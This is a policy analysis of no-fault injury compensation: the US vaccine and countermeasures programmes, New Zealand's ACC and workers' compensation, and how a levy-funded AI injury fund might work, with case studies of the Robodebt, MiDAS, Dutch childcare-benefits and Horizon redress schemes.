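The best-documented American example is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, explains that a wave of lawsuits over childhood vaccines had led some manufacturers to leave the market and others to raise their prices. Congress wanted to keep the remaining manufacturers in business and to compensate injured people through a less adversarial process than a lawsuit.

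### A vaccine claim from petition to payment

Suppose a woman gets a flu vaccination and her shoulder starts to hurt the next day. Eight months later she still can't lift her arm above her head. A badly placed injection can damage the joint, and such injuries are now a common reason for claims.

She files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), not against the nurse or the manufacturer. She must file within three years of her first symptom, and the effects must normally have lasted more than six months. Doctors at the department's Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) review her medical records, and Justice Department lawyers represent the government.

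Her injury appears on the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists the injuries for each vaccine and how soon symptoms must begin. For shoulder injuries, the limit is 48 hours. Because her case matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused her injury. The government can still defeat the claim by proving that something else, such as an old sports injury, was the more likely cause.

If her injury were not on the Table, she would have to prove causation herself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), the courts require a medical theory of how the vaccine could cause the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect showing that it did, and a suitable interval between the vaccination and the injury. Claimants often need a medical expert for this.

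A special master, a court officer who works much like a judge, decides the claim, sometimes without a hearing. More often the two sides settle. In *Report from the Department of Justice*, Pearlman (2025) counts 1,452 compensated cases between June 2024 and November 2025. HHS had conceded only 592 of them, and most of the others ended in a settlement. A payment therefore doesn't necessarily mean anyone has found that the vaccine caused the injury.

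The award covers medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The total has no limit, according to HRSA (2025), but the payment for a death is also $250,000. Congress has never raised either figure. If both had risen with prices since the programme opened in 1988, each would now be roughly $700,000.

The programme pays the woman's lawyer separately, and the lawyer may not take a share of her award. It usually pays the lawyer even if the claim fails, as long as the woman made it in good faith and had a reasonable basis for it.

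If she accepts the award, she can't sue the manufacturer or the person who vaccinated her for the same injury. If she rejects it, she may sue, although the law bars most claims over unavoidable side effects. She may also withdraw her petition and sue if the special master hasn't decided it within 240 days.

### What the programme pays and what it costs

HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) gives totals from October 1988 to 1 August 2026.

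| | Vaccine programme |
|---|---|
| Petitions filed | 30,096 |
| Compensated | 13,310 |
| Dismissed | 13,360 |
| Paid out, including lawyers' fees | About $5.7 billion |
| Average time to a decision | 2 to 3 years |

Compensated and dismissed claims are evenly split overall, but in the 2025 fiscal year the programme compensated 80% of the claims it decided. Nearly a third of all its dismissals came in 2011 and 2012, when it cleared a backlog of claims that vaccines had caused autism. Special masters had already examined the evidence and found no link. In 2017, HHS added shoulder injuries to the Table, which made many more claims easy to win.

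Those claims are also smaller, with an average award of about $138,000 in 2025, compared with about $400,000 in 2015. Lawyers' fees have not fallen with the awards, and rose from 9% of the money paid out in 2015 to 31% in 2025. A $60,000 claim for a shoulder injury may need nearly as much paperwork as a $600,000 claim, so a fund that compensates many modest injuries can spend heavily on lawyers even if nobody disputes fault.

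A tax on vaccines pays for the awards. The rate is $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella dose is taxed $2.25. This is enough because compensated injuries are rare, at about two per million doses distributed since 2006. By September 2025 the fund held $4.66 billion, and it earned more from interest that year than from the tax.

The delays come mostly from having too few special masters for the caseload, not from a lack of money. The law limits the programme to eight, and they had more than 3,400 petitions pending at the end of September 2025. Annual filings had grown by 62% in ten years.

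### Why few Covid claims succeed

People who blame a Covid vaccine for an injury have to use another programme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. Congress created it in 2005 for vaccines, drugs and devices used in public health emergencies. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) gives the results for Covid claims up to 1 June 2026.

| Covid claims | Number |
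|---|---|
| Filed | 14,152 |
| Decided | 7,407 |
| Found eligible | 109 |
| Paid so far | 60 |
| Denied because requested medical records were missing | 2,944 |
| Denied because the claim was late | 2,633 |
| Denied for lack of proof or of a covered injury | 1,457 |
| Denied because the product was not covered or not specified | 264 |

About three-quarters of the denials were for missing records or missed deadlines. Claimants must file within one year of using the product, according to GAO, the US government's audit office. Someone whose symptoms developed slowly, or whose doctor took months to suspect the vaccine, could easily miss that deadline. The programme also doesn't pay for lawyers, who in the main vaccine programme have a reason to collect records and turn away hopeless claims.

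Proof is the other obstacle. Only 7% of the claims that didn't fail on records, deadlines or coverage were eligible. Covid vaccines have no injury table, so claimants can't rely on a presumption and need "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused the injury. HRSA staff decide each case without a judge or a hearing, and a claimant who loses can only ask for reconsideration within the department.

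The rules may not explain the whole gap between the two programmes. Covid vaccines were new and politically divisive, and people may have filed more claims for illnesses that would have happened anyway. But a one-year deadline and a requirement for direct proof would also defeat many genuine claims.

Even successful claimants may receive little. The programme pays for lost earnings, death benefits and medical costs that nobody else has paid, but not for pain and suffering. KFF found that 74% of the programme's payments were below $10,000, although one reached $5.9 million. HRSA (2025) lists a payment of $30.93 for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, after a 2009 swine flu vaccination.

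HHS planned to propose a Covid injury table in November 2026 and take public comments until January 2027, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. A table could help people with recognised injuries such as myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that Covid vaccines occasionally cause in young men. But in Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*, the lawyer Richard Hughes IV warns that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., might list injuries without sound evidence and argue that no court could review the decision. Kennedy once called the Covid vaccine "the deadliest vaccine ever made". Alternatively, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act* (2026) would let people injured by Covid vaccines use the main programme.

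### New Zealand and workers' compensation

New Zealand avoids most arguments about products by covering accidents in general. Since 1974, its Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) has paid anyone injured by accident in the country, including tourists. It covers treatment, rehabilitation and usually 80% of lost earnings, and it receives about two million claims a year from a population of just over five million. In exchange, people can't sue for compensation if the ACC covers their injury.

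ACC's deadlines favour the claimant. People should claim within a year, but ACC can't refuse a late claim unless the delay makes it hard to assess. If ACC misses the legal deadline for a decision, it must treat the injury as covered. That gives ACC a reason to hire enough staff, and the American programmes have no such incentive.

Until 2005, the scheme required people injured by medical treatment to show either that a health professional had made an error or that the injury was both rare and severe. Doctors were reluctant to support claims that might lead to a finding against them. Parliament removed the test, and patients now need to show that treatment caused the injury and that the injury was not an ordinary consequence of the treatment.

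New Zealand's no-fault scheme still leads to arguments over causation, because it excludes most illness. Someone paralysed in a fall receives 80% of their earnings, while someone paralysed by a stroke may have to live on a much smaller welfare benefit. The scheme covers mental injury without a physical injury in only a few situations, so it would exclude many people harmed by a companion chatbot.

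Workers' compensation, which American states began adopting in the 1910s, is a narrower bargain. An injured employee gets medical care and typically about two-thirds of lost wages without proving that the employer was careless, but normally can't sue the employer. The employee may still sue an outside company, such as the maker of a defective machine, and the employer's insurer can often recover what it paid from any damages the employee wins.

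| | Vaccine programme | Countermeasures programme | New Zealand | Workers' compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant shows | An injury on the Table, or causation | Direct causation, unless a table applies | Injury by accident | Injury that arose from work |
| Lawyers' fees | Fund pays, usually win or lose | Claimant pays | Claimant mostly pays, but most claims need no lawyer | Often a limited share of the award |
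| Who funds it | Tax on each dose | Congress | Levies on employers, earners and vehicles, plus taxes | Employers, through insurance |
| Right to sue | After the programme has decided, with limits | Almost none | Only for punitive damages | Outside companies, but not usually the employer |

Workers' compensation handles a broken leg well because the time and place of the injury are clear. It does badly with diseases that appear decades after exposure to a chemical, and many of these cases never lead to a claim. Some states therefore presume that certain cancers in firefighters come from their work. An AI fund would likewise handle sudden injuries, such as overdoses, more easily than slow ones, such as a depression that months of conversation with a chatbot may have worsened.

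### Choices for an AI fund

An AI fund would first have to decide which injuries count. A broad fund like New Zealand's would cover the overdoses in the dosing example without asking where the dose came from, because its definition of an accident includes swallowing something harmful. An injured parent could receive treatment and lost earnings even if the deployer had deleted the conversation. But ACC might never learn that a chatbot was involved, so it could neither charge the deployer nor warn anyone else.

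A narrower fund needs a rule for linking the injury to the AI system. It could copy the Vaccine Injury Table, with each entry listing a type of error, an injury and a time limit. One entry might cover a recommended dose above the safe maximum, followed within 48 hours by an overdose of the same medicine. Claimants with an unlisted injury could try to prove causation separately.

For AI, that list would need constant updating. HHS must consult an expert commission and allow 180 days for public comment before it changes the Vaccine Injury Table. This makes it harder for a minister to add injuries for political reasons, but six months is slow when a chatbot may change every few weeks. An AI fund could list broad kinds of error, such as wrong doses, instead of particular models.

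The fund also has to choose what to pay for. Limiting payments to medical bills and lost wages keeps costs down, but provides very little to a child or a retired person with no wages to lose. A fixed payment for pain is quick to calculate, but inflation reduces its value unless the law ties it to prices, as the example of Congress's $250,000 limit shows.

Taxpayers, developers, deployers or users could fund the compensation. Deployers know how many people use their products, so a levy on them would be fairly easy to collect. A levy on developers would be simpler still because there are fewer of them, but it would miss models that anyone can download and run for free.

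Claimants could keep the right to sue, lose it, or have to choose between suing and accepting the fund's offer once they have seen it, as in the vaccine programme. The last option seems best for an untested fund, since people can reject a poor offer. But a company that still faces lawsuits will be less willing to pay the levy.

Finally, the fund needs a way to get money back from careless companies. American law lets the vaccine fund, after paying a claimant, take over that person's legal rights up to the amount of the award. A similar power would be more useful with AI, because a fund that had paid 50 people for the same error could spread the cost of expert tests across all 50 claims.

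### Proposals for AI funds

Those who have proposed compensation without proof of fault so far differ mainly over which victims they think the courts will fail. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (2021), Olivia Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi worry about harm nobody could have foreseen. Courts often limit liability to foreseeable harm, but an AI system may do something its makers did not expect. Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose guarantee schemes like those that repay savers when a bank fails. The schemes would cover claims that are very hard or impossible to win in court, and the AI industry would provide at least part of the money.

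The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that a fund could supplement compulsory insurance for robots and pay for damage that no policy covered. Two years later, an expert group advising the European Commission said that funds could help people who were legally entitled to compensation but could not collect it. Such a fund would help someone whose claim was against a bankrupt deployer, but not someone who could not prove a claim.

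*Who Foots the Bill?* (Tran, 2025) focuses on regulatory sandboxes, in which a government lets selected companies test new products under supervision and temporarily relaxes some rules. Claimants often try to prove negligence by pointing to a broken rule, so relaxing the rules can weaken their claims. Tran argues that the state should share the cost because it approved and supervised the test, and proposes a state-backed no-fault scheme modelled on the vaccine programmes. In the paper's five examples, from the EU, Britain, Utah, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, no government clearly accepts liability, and Utah expressly refuses it.

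In a second paper, from 2026, Tran examines injuries that cross borders. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-source model. If the chatbot gives wrong health information, local courts have jurisdiction over the company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Tran considers pooled funds and strict liability as remedies but proposes no specific institution, because rival governments have little reason to agree on one. Haykel also includes a no-fault fund, alongside liability rules and safety incentives.

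| Proposal | Would it pay for the dosing injuries? |
|---|---|
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | Probably, for people with little chance in court |
| European Parliament | Yes, if insurance did not cover them |
| Tran (2025) | Only if the assistant were part of a supervised test |
| Tran (2026) | Perhaps, if the developer and the victims were in different countries |

Tran raises a good objection to public funding. Vaccines protect people who never take them, which helps justify sharing the cost of rare injuries among everyone. Many AI products bring no comparable public benefit, and if taxpayers paid for the injuries these products cause, they would be subsidising private companies. A levy on the industry avoids this problem, but the size of the levy depends heavily on the rules for claims.

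### The levy in the dosing example

After the March update, the health assistant injures 20 people a month. If each injury costs an assumed $100,000, the levy for each person who asks about a dose is:

20 × $100,000 / 400,000 = $5 a month

Before the update, with two injuries a month, the levy would have been $0.50. The vaccine programme needs only $0.75 per disease because it compensates about two people per million doses, while the updated assistant injures 50 people per million answers. In 2025 the vaccine programme also paid lawyers about 45 cents for every dollar it awarded. Legal costs at that rate would raise the levy from $5 to about $7.20.

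The levy also depends on what claimants must prove. Suppose that each month another 60 of the assistant's users receive a safe answer but are injured by an overdose for some other reason, such as misreading a label. Suppose also that only five of the 20 people injured by its advice saved the conversation.

| What a claimant must show | People paid each month | Monthly cost | Levy per person |
|---|---|---|---|
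| A saved copy of the dangerous answer | 5 | $0.5 million | $1.25 |
| A dangerous answer in the deployer's logs | 20 | $2 million | $5 |
| Only that they asked about the medicine and then overdosed | 80 | $8 million | $20 |

The strictest rule costs the least because it leaves 15 people unpaid. A rule that presumes the assistant caused every overdose pays all 20 people, but three-quarters of the money goes to people the assistant did not harm. The middle rule works best, but only if the logs still exist.

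A fund could therefore use the middle rule for deployers that keep their logs and the broad presumption for those that delete them. Deployers that delete their logs would then pay an extra $15 per person each month. This would be a strong incentive to keep records, perhaps too strong given the loss of privacy for users, so the rule should cover only answers about doses and only for a limited time.

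All of these figures assume that everyone who qualifies makes a claim. If 94% of the injured never connected their overdose with the chatbot, a fund using the middle rule would pay about 1.2 claims a month and need a levy of only $0.30. A low levy could therefore mean that the product is safe or that its victims don't know they can claim. Notifying victims would raise the levy, so a deployer that paid the levy would have a financial reason not to notify them unless the law required it.

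### Deterrence and fairness between firms

Critics argue that companies will take less care if a fund pays for their mistakes, and Quebec's experience supports them. In 1978 the province introduced no-fault compensation for car injuries, with premiums that did not depend on a driver's record, and some studies found that road deaths then rose.

Evidence from workers' compensation suggests the opposite. Insurers charge larger employers more if their workers have more injuries than is normal for the industry, so dangerous workplaces cost more to run. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated around 1990 that the US rate of deaths at work would have been at least a fifth higher without the system. The estimate is old, but it suggests that a no-fault scheme can improve safety if its premiums rise with risk.

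The same pricing limits how much careful companies pay for careless ones. Suppose ten deployers each have 400,000 users. Nine of them injure two people each a month, and the one with the faulty update injures 20. Together they injure 38 people that month, at a cost of $3.8 million.

| Levy per person each month | Each of the nine careful deployers | Deployer with the faulty update |
|---|---|---|
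| Same for everyone | $0.95 | $0.95 |
| Half based on the firm's own record | About $0.73 | About $2.98 |
| Based entirely on its own record | $0.50 | $5.00 |

Under the flat levy, the careful firms pay almost twice the cost of the injuries they cause, while the careless one pays less than a fifth. If each firm instead pays according to its own injury record, the update costs the deployer an extra $1.8 million a month. A pharmacist could check 3,000 answers in about 50 hours, so testing the update first would cost far less.

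Records based on injuries alone would be unreliable, though. A careful deployer averaging two injuries a month would have four or more about one month in seven by chance. The fund could average over a longer period, or set the levy by the share of dangerous answers in a random sample, which gives much larger numbers to work with. Sampling would also keep companies from lowering their levy by discouraging claims, which they have a reason to do when premiums depend on claims, as in workers' compensation.

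If the deployer had skipped basic checks, the fund could pay the victims first and then sue the deployer for the money. Victims would not have to wait for the outcome, and making the firm at fault repay the fund would add to the deterrent. The fund would recover little from a company with no assets, which is a reason to require deployers to pay the levy in advance.

### Unlisted injuries and false claims

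An injury table suits vaccines because each one causes only a few known injuries, usually within days or weeks. A general chatbot can contribute to an overdose, a lost job, a false accusation or a suicide, so nobody could list every possibility.

This is a strong argument against one fund for all AI harms, but a weak one against a fund for a few well-understood injuries. The US vaccine programme started with six vaccines and now covers 16. An AI fund could start with physical injuries from health advice and add others as evidence accumulated. People with unlisted injuries would be no worse off than now if they kept their right to sue.

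Fraud is a more practical problem. Someone could question the assistant until it recommended a dangerous dose, save the answer and claim to have taken the medicine. A fund could reduce this risk by requiring hospital records, such as blood test results, and by checking the full conversation for signs that the user tried to provoke the error. Paying only documented medical costs and lost earnings would make small frauds less profitable, but it would also deny honest claimants payment for pain.

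Strict checks on claims can do more harm than the fraud they prevent. The countermeasures programme rejected 2,944 Covid claims because medical records were missing, and some of those claimants may have had real injuries but no help with the paperwork. An AI fund could avoid some of these rejections by collecting the records itself, with the claimant's permission, and by requiring the deployer to supply the conversation.

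## Four large repairs of wrong computer decisions

Governments have several times had to repay thousands of people who had been wrongly accused of owing money because of a computer system. Four such repairs have detailed public records: Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in Michigan, the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands and Horizon in the United Kingdom.

Most of these systems were not AI in the modern sense. Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules, and Horizon was accounting software. Only the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model trained on past cases, and even there officials and harsh repayment rules caused much of the damage.

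These cases are still relevant to AI because a faulty rule, like a faulty model update, repeats the same error for everyone it affects. Officials also trusted the computer's output over the word of the people accused, and the accusing institutions held most of the records that could have disproved the accusations.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was meant to recover welfare overpayments. It relied on income averaging, which spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. People who disputed a debt often had to find payslips that were several years old.

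The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a wider count of more than 500,000 victims.

Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme that month. In 2020 the government cancelled every debt based on averaging and began refunds. It knew who had paid and how much, so people did not have to prove their claims.

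A class action settlement that year had a headline value of A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. Only about A$112 million was extra compensation, or roughly A$300 for each person who had paid. The royal commission had a budget of about A$30 million, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). It later heard that officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality. Lawyers used this new evidence to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. People who settle before an investigation may therefore accept far too little.

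### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) looked for fraud in unemployment claims by checking them against other records. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that the state had no human double-check the $52 million system's conclusions and automatically added large penalties. The state then seized people's pay and tax refunds, according to the State of Michigan (2022).

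The unemployment agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings made against 49,910 people between October 2013 and August 2015. It reversed 85% of the accusations and began refunding $20.8 million, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). As in Australia, the agency could work from its own list of cases.

Refunds did not compensate people for losing a home or going bankrupt, and a class action filed in 2015 sought damages. According to Legal News, Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claims only from people whose money the state had first collected on or after 9 March 2015. This excluded many of the earliest victims. Those still eligible had to return a claim form by 14 April 2023 (State of Michigan, 2023).

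The $20 million settlement covered about 3,000 people and gave them more than the state had wrongly taken (Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024)). The judge congratulated the lawyers on "a 100 percent settlement or better" for the people they could represent (MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024)). But the settlement covered only 6% of the people in the agency's review.

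### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff should check. The model gave each application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff saw which applications had high scores but not why.

Officials, not the model, decided that a parent owed money, sometimes after treating everyone who used a suspect childcare agency as a likely fraudster. A parent who could not document a small part of the costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit, often thousands of euros. If officials decided that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also refused a payment plan. Fixing the model alone would have left these rules in place.

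Parents were complaining by 2014, and the government acknowledged the injustice in 2019. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The country's human rights institute had ruled on 31 complaints and found unlawful discrimination in 28.

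### Post Office Horizon

The Horizon computer system recorded sales and cash in British post offices. Its bugs sometimes made money appear to be missing from a branch. The Post Office held postmasters, who ran the branches under contract, responsible for the shortfalls. Some paid from their savings, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew before the system's launch in 1999 that it could produce false losses. Postmasters began complaining almost at once, but the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence, and the Post Office also brought many of the prosecutions.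 The postmasters had no equivalent of an air-accident investigator who could demand the evidence on their behalf.

In 2019, about 20 years after the first complaints, 555 claimants won two judgments against the Post Office. They settled for £57.75 million, most of which went to their lawyers and the investors who had funded the case. The government later set up a separate scheme to compensate them properly.

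By 31 July 2026 the schemes had paid £1,666 million to more than 13,300 claimants, according to the UK business department's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (2026) reports that the total had passed £1.7 billion by October.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Fixed rule | Fixed rules | Learned risk score, plus officials' decisions | Accounting software |
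| Error | Treated average income as actual income | Treated mismatched records as fraud | Treated parents as fraudsters and reclaimed too much | Showed losses that had not happened |
| People affected | Over 400,000 | Up to 49,910 | 43,753 parents | Over 13,300 paid so far |
| First complaints to admission | About 3 years | About 3 years | About 5 years | About 20 years |
| How the state found victims | Its own debt records | Its own case records, then claim forms | Applications | Applications and court records |
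| What it reversed | All debts based on averaging | 85% of fraud findings | Wrongful demands for repayment | Convictions and demands for shortfalls |
| Paid or refunded | Over A$860 million, with A$475 million more agreed | About $41 million | Over €1.7 billion to parents | Over £1.7 billion |
| Cost of running the repair | Up to A$60 million for the 2025 settlement | No clear public total | 1,889 full-time posts; €6.9 billion for the whole operation, including payments | £126 million in legal costs, plus £57 million in claimants' fees |

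The running costs are not directly comparable. The Dutch total includes cancelled debts, payments to children and help from local councils, while the British figures leave out non-legal staff.

### Automatic refunds and the Dutch flat payment

Automatic refunds are quick and exact when the loss is a sum in the government's own accounts. The harm that followed from the loss, such as an eviction, cannot be measured automatically. Automatic refunds also would not work in the dosing example, where the logs do not show who was injured.

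In late 2020 the Dutch government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. To pay people quickly, officials gave each application a brief check first and a full assessment later. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the Dutch House of Representatives, shows that the brief check missed 14,805 people whom the full assessment later recognised, about a third of all the victims.

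The full assessment started with the benefit that the parent had wrongly lost. It added 25% of that sum for financial harm and €500 for every half-year the problem had lasted. Leaving out interest and other costs, a parent who lost €10,000 and waited eight years would be owed:

€10,000 + €2,500 + (16 × €500) = €20,500

The parent would still receive €30,000, because that was the minimum. The average award was about €40,400, but roughly 23,000 parents received no more than the flat sum after the full assessment. The assessment was therefore much more useful for deciding who was a victim than how much most victims should get. Parents also received an explanation of what had happened to them, which a flat payment does not provide.

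Officials took until the end of 2025 to finish nearly all the assessments. By then, courts had ordered officials 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and officials had missed the date 14,083 times. Parents with larger losses must make a further claim. About 19,000 had done so by March 2026, and the government had settled about 3,300 of those claims. It hopes to finish by the end of 2027 and has budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole operation.

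### Fixed offers to postmasters

The Post Office's main scheme was for postmasters who had repaid false shortfalls but had no conviction. It began in 2020 by assessing each claim individually, which was slow and did not reliably produce fair results. The inquiry criticised the Post Office and its lawyers for an "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" in many cases, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*.

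In 2024 the government introduced a fixed offer of £75,000 and topped up earlier settlements below that amount. The top-ups have cost about £120 million, which means many of the first claimants had waited for an individual assessment and received less than the later fixed sum. More than 9,300 people in this scheme have now taken the fixed offer, about three-quarters of the settled claims.

A fixed sum would have badly underpaid others. In the scheme for the people who sued, 158 of the 457 who have settled took the fixed sum of £75,000. The rest received roughly £700,000 each on average. They probably chose assessment because their losses were large, which is a good reason to let people choose.

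Two schemes for convicted postmasters show how much legal work a fixed offer can save. The first mostly negotiated individual claims, while the second offers a fixed £600,000 and has paid an average of about £590,000. The legal costs are published in *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026).

| Legal and professional costs, as a share of compensation | Mostly negotiated | Mostly fixed |
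|---|---|---|
| Running the scheme | 26% | 1% |
| Claimants' lawyers and experts | 10% | 5% |

The fixed offer probably explains much of the difference. It does not explain all of it, because the first scheme also had to work out how much to pay for a wrongful conviction, and the second could build on that work.

The inquiry recommended that the government pay for claimants in the main scheme to get legal advice before choosing between the fixed offer and an assessment. It also recommended that people who chose assessment in any of the schemes be able to take the fixed sum instead within three months of their first offer. Without that option, a cautious person with a strong claim may accept too little.

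The same choice could work in the dosing example. Suppose that of the 50 people injured in the first two and a half months, 40 lost $5,000 each and 10 lost $480,000 each, an average of $100,000. A flat offer of $10,000 would satisfy the 40 and leave only 10 claims to assess. It would overpay each of the 40 by $5,000, so if assessing a claim costs more than that, the flat offer is cheaper as well as faster.

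### People the schemes missed

Schemes that rely on applications can miss most victims at first. The Post Office's main scheme had received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021. Another 12,192 arrived later, so a strict deadline that month would have excluded five-sixths of the eventual claimants. In the Netherlands, 286 parents claimed for additional losses in the two months after the deadline of 31 March 2026, according to a letter to the lower house of parliament. Officials there consider each late claim individually.

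Victims can also fall outside a scheme's legal boundaries. Convicted postmasters originally had to appeal one by one, and the courts had cleared 111 by the time the first conviction scheme closed. Because individual appeals were taking too long, Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once in 2024, accepting that this might clear a few guilty people. But the law did not cover the benefits department's prosecutions of about 100 postmasters. The department's reviews of those cases were still facing delays in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

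The Post Office also ran the main compensation scheme for its own victims. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) argues that the Post Office's approach, more than its lawyers, made the process slow and adversarial. The inquiry recommended a permanent public body to run compensation schemes for people wronged by public institutions. Such a body could keep experienced staff and would have less reason to defend the original decisions. It would not be enough by itself, since the Dutch government set up a dedicated organisation and still missed thousands of court deadlines.

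### What the money did not repair

The Horizon inquiry heard from people who had lost their homes, businesses, health and reputations. Some postmasters died before a court cleared them. The inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal and that at least 59 more had contemplated suicide. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports a link between Robodebt and a number of suicides.

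Quashing a conviction removes the criminal record but cannot return years in prison. Cancelling a debt may not reverse what people did to pay it, such as selling a house or borrowing from relatives. When Michigan settled, Attorney General Dana Nessel said the money "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced" (InsuranceNewsNet, *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency*).

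Dutch authorities also placed more than 1,600 children of affected parents outside their homes between 2015 and 2021. Statistics Netherlands later compared these families with similar ones outside the affair and found no clear difference in how often authorities intervened, so nobody knows how many of the separations the affair caused. The payment of up to €10,000 per child is a small acknowledgement for a family that the affair did separate.

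The Dutch government has paid about 115,000 children and has separate schemes for former partners and bereaved relatives. In Britain, the inquiry had to recommend compensation for close relatives who suffered serious harm of their own. The Dutch government was asked how many people it had helped enough to get on with their lives, and replied that it could not give a number.

### Who paid for the repairs

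A solvent state backed each of the four repairs. Michigan's legislature set aside $20 million for the settlement, and the Dutch and British governments could keep adding money as more victims came forward. In Britain, the share to be paid by the supplier, Fujitsu, remained unsettled. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee was still urging the company to make an interim payment "immediately", according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

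A small AI company could not have paid for any of these repairs. If it went bankrupt, there might be no money to compensate its victims and no staff or records to process their claims. Governments could also quash convictions and cancel tax debts, which no company can do. If an AI system's false report led to a conviction, its deployer could admit the error and pay compensation, but only a court or a legislature could overturn the conviction.
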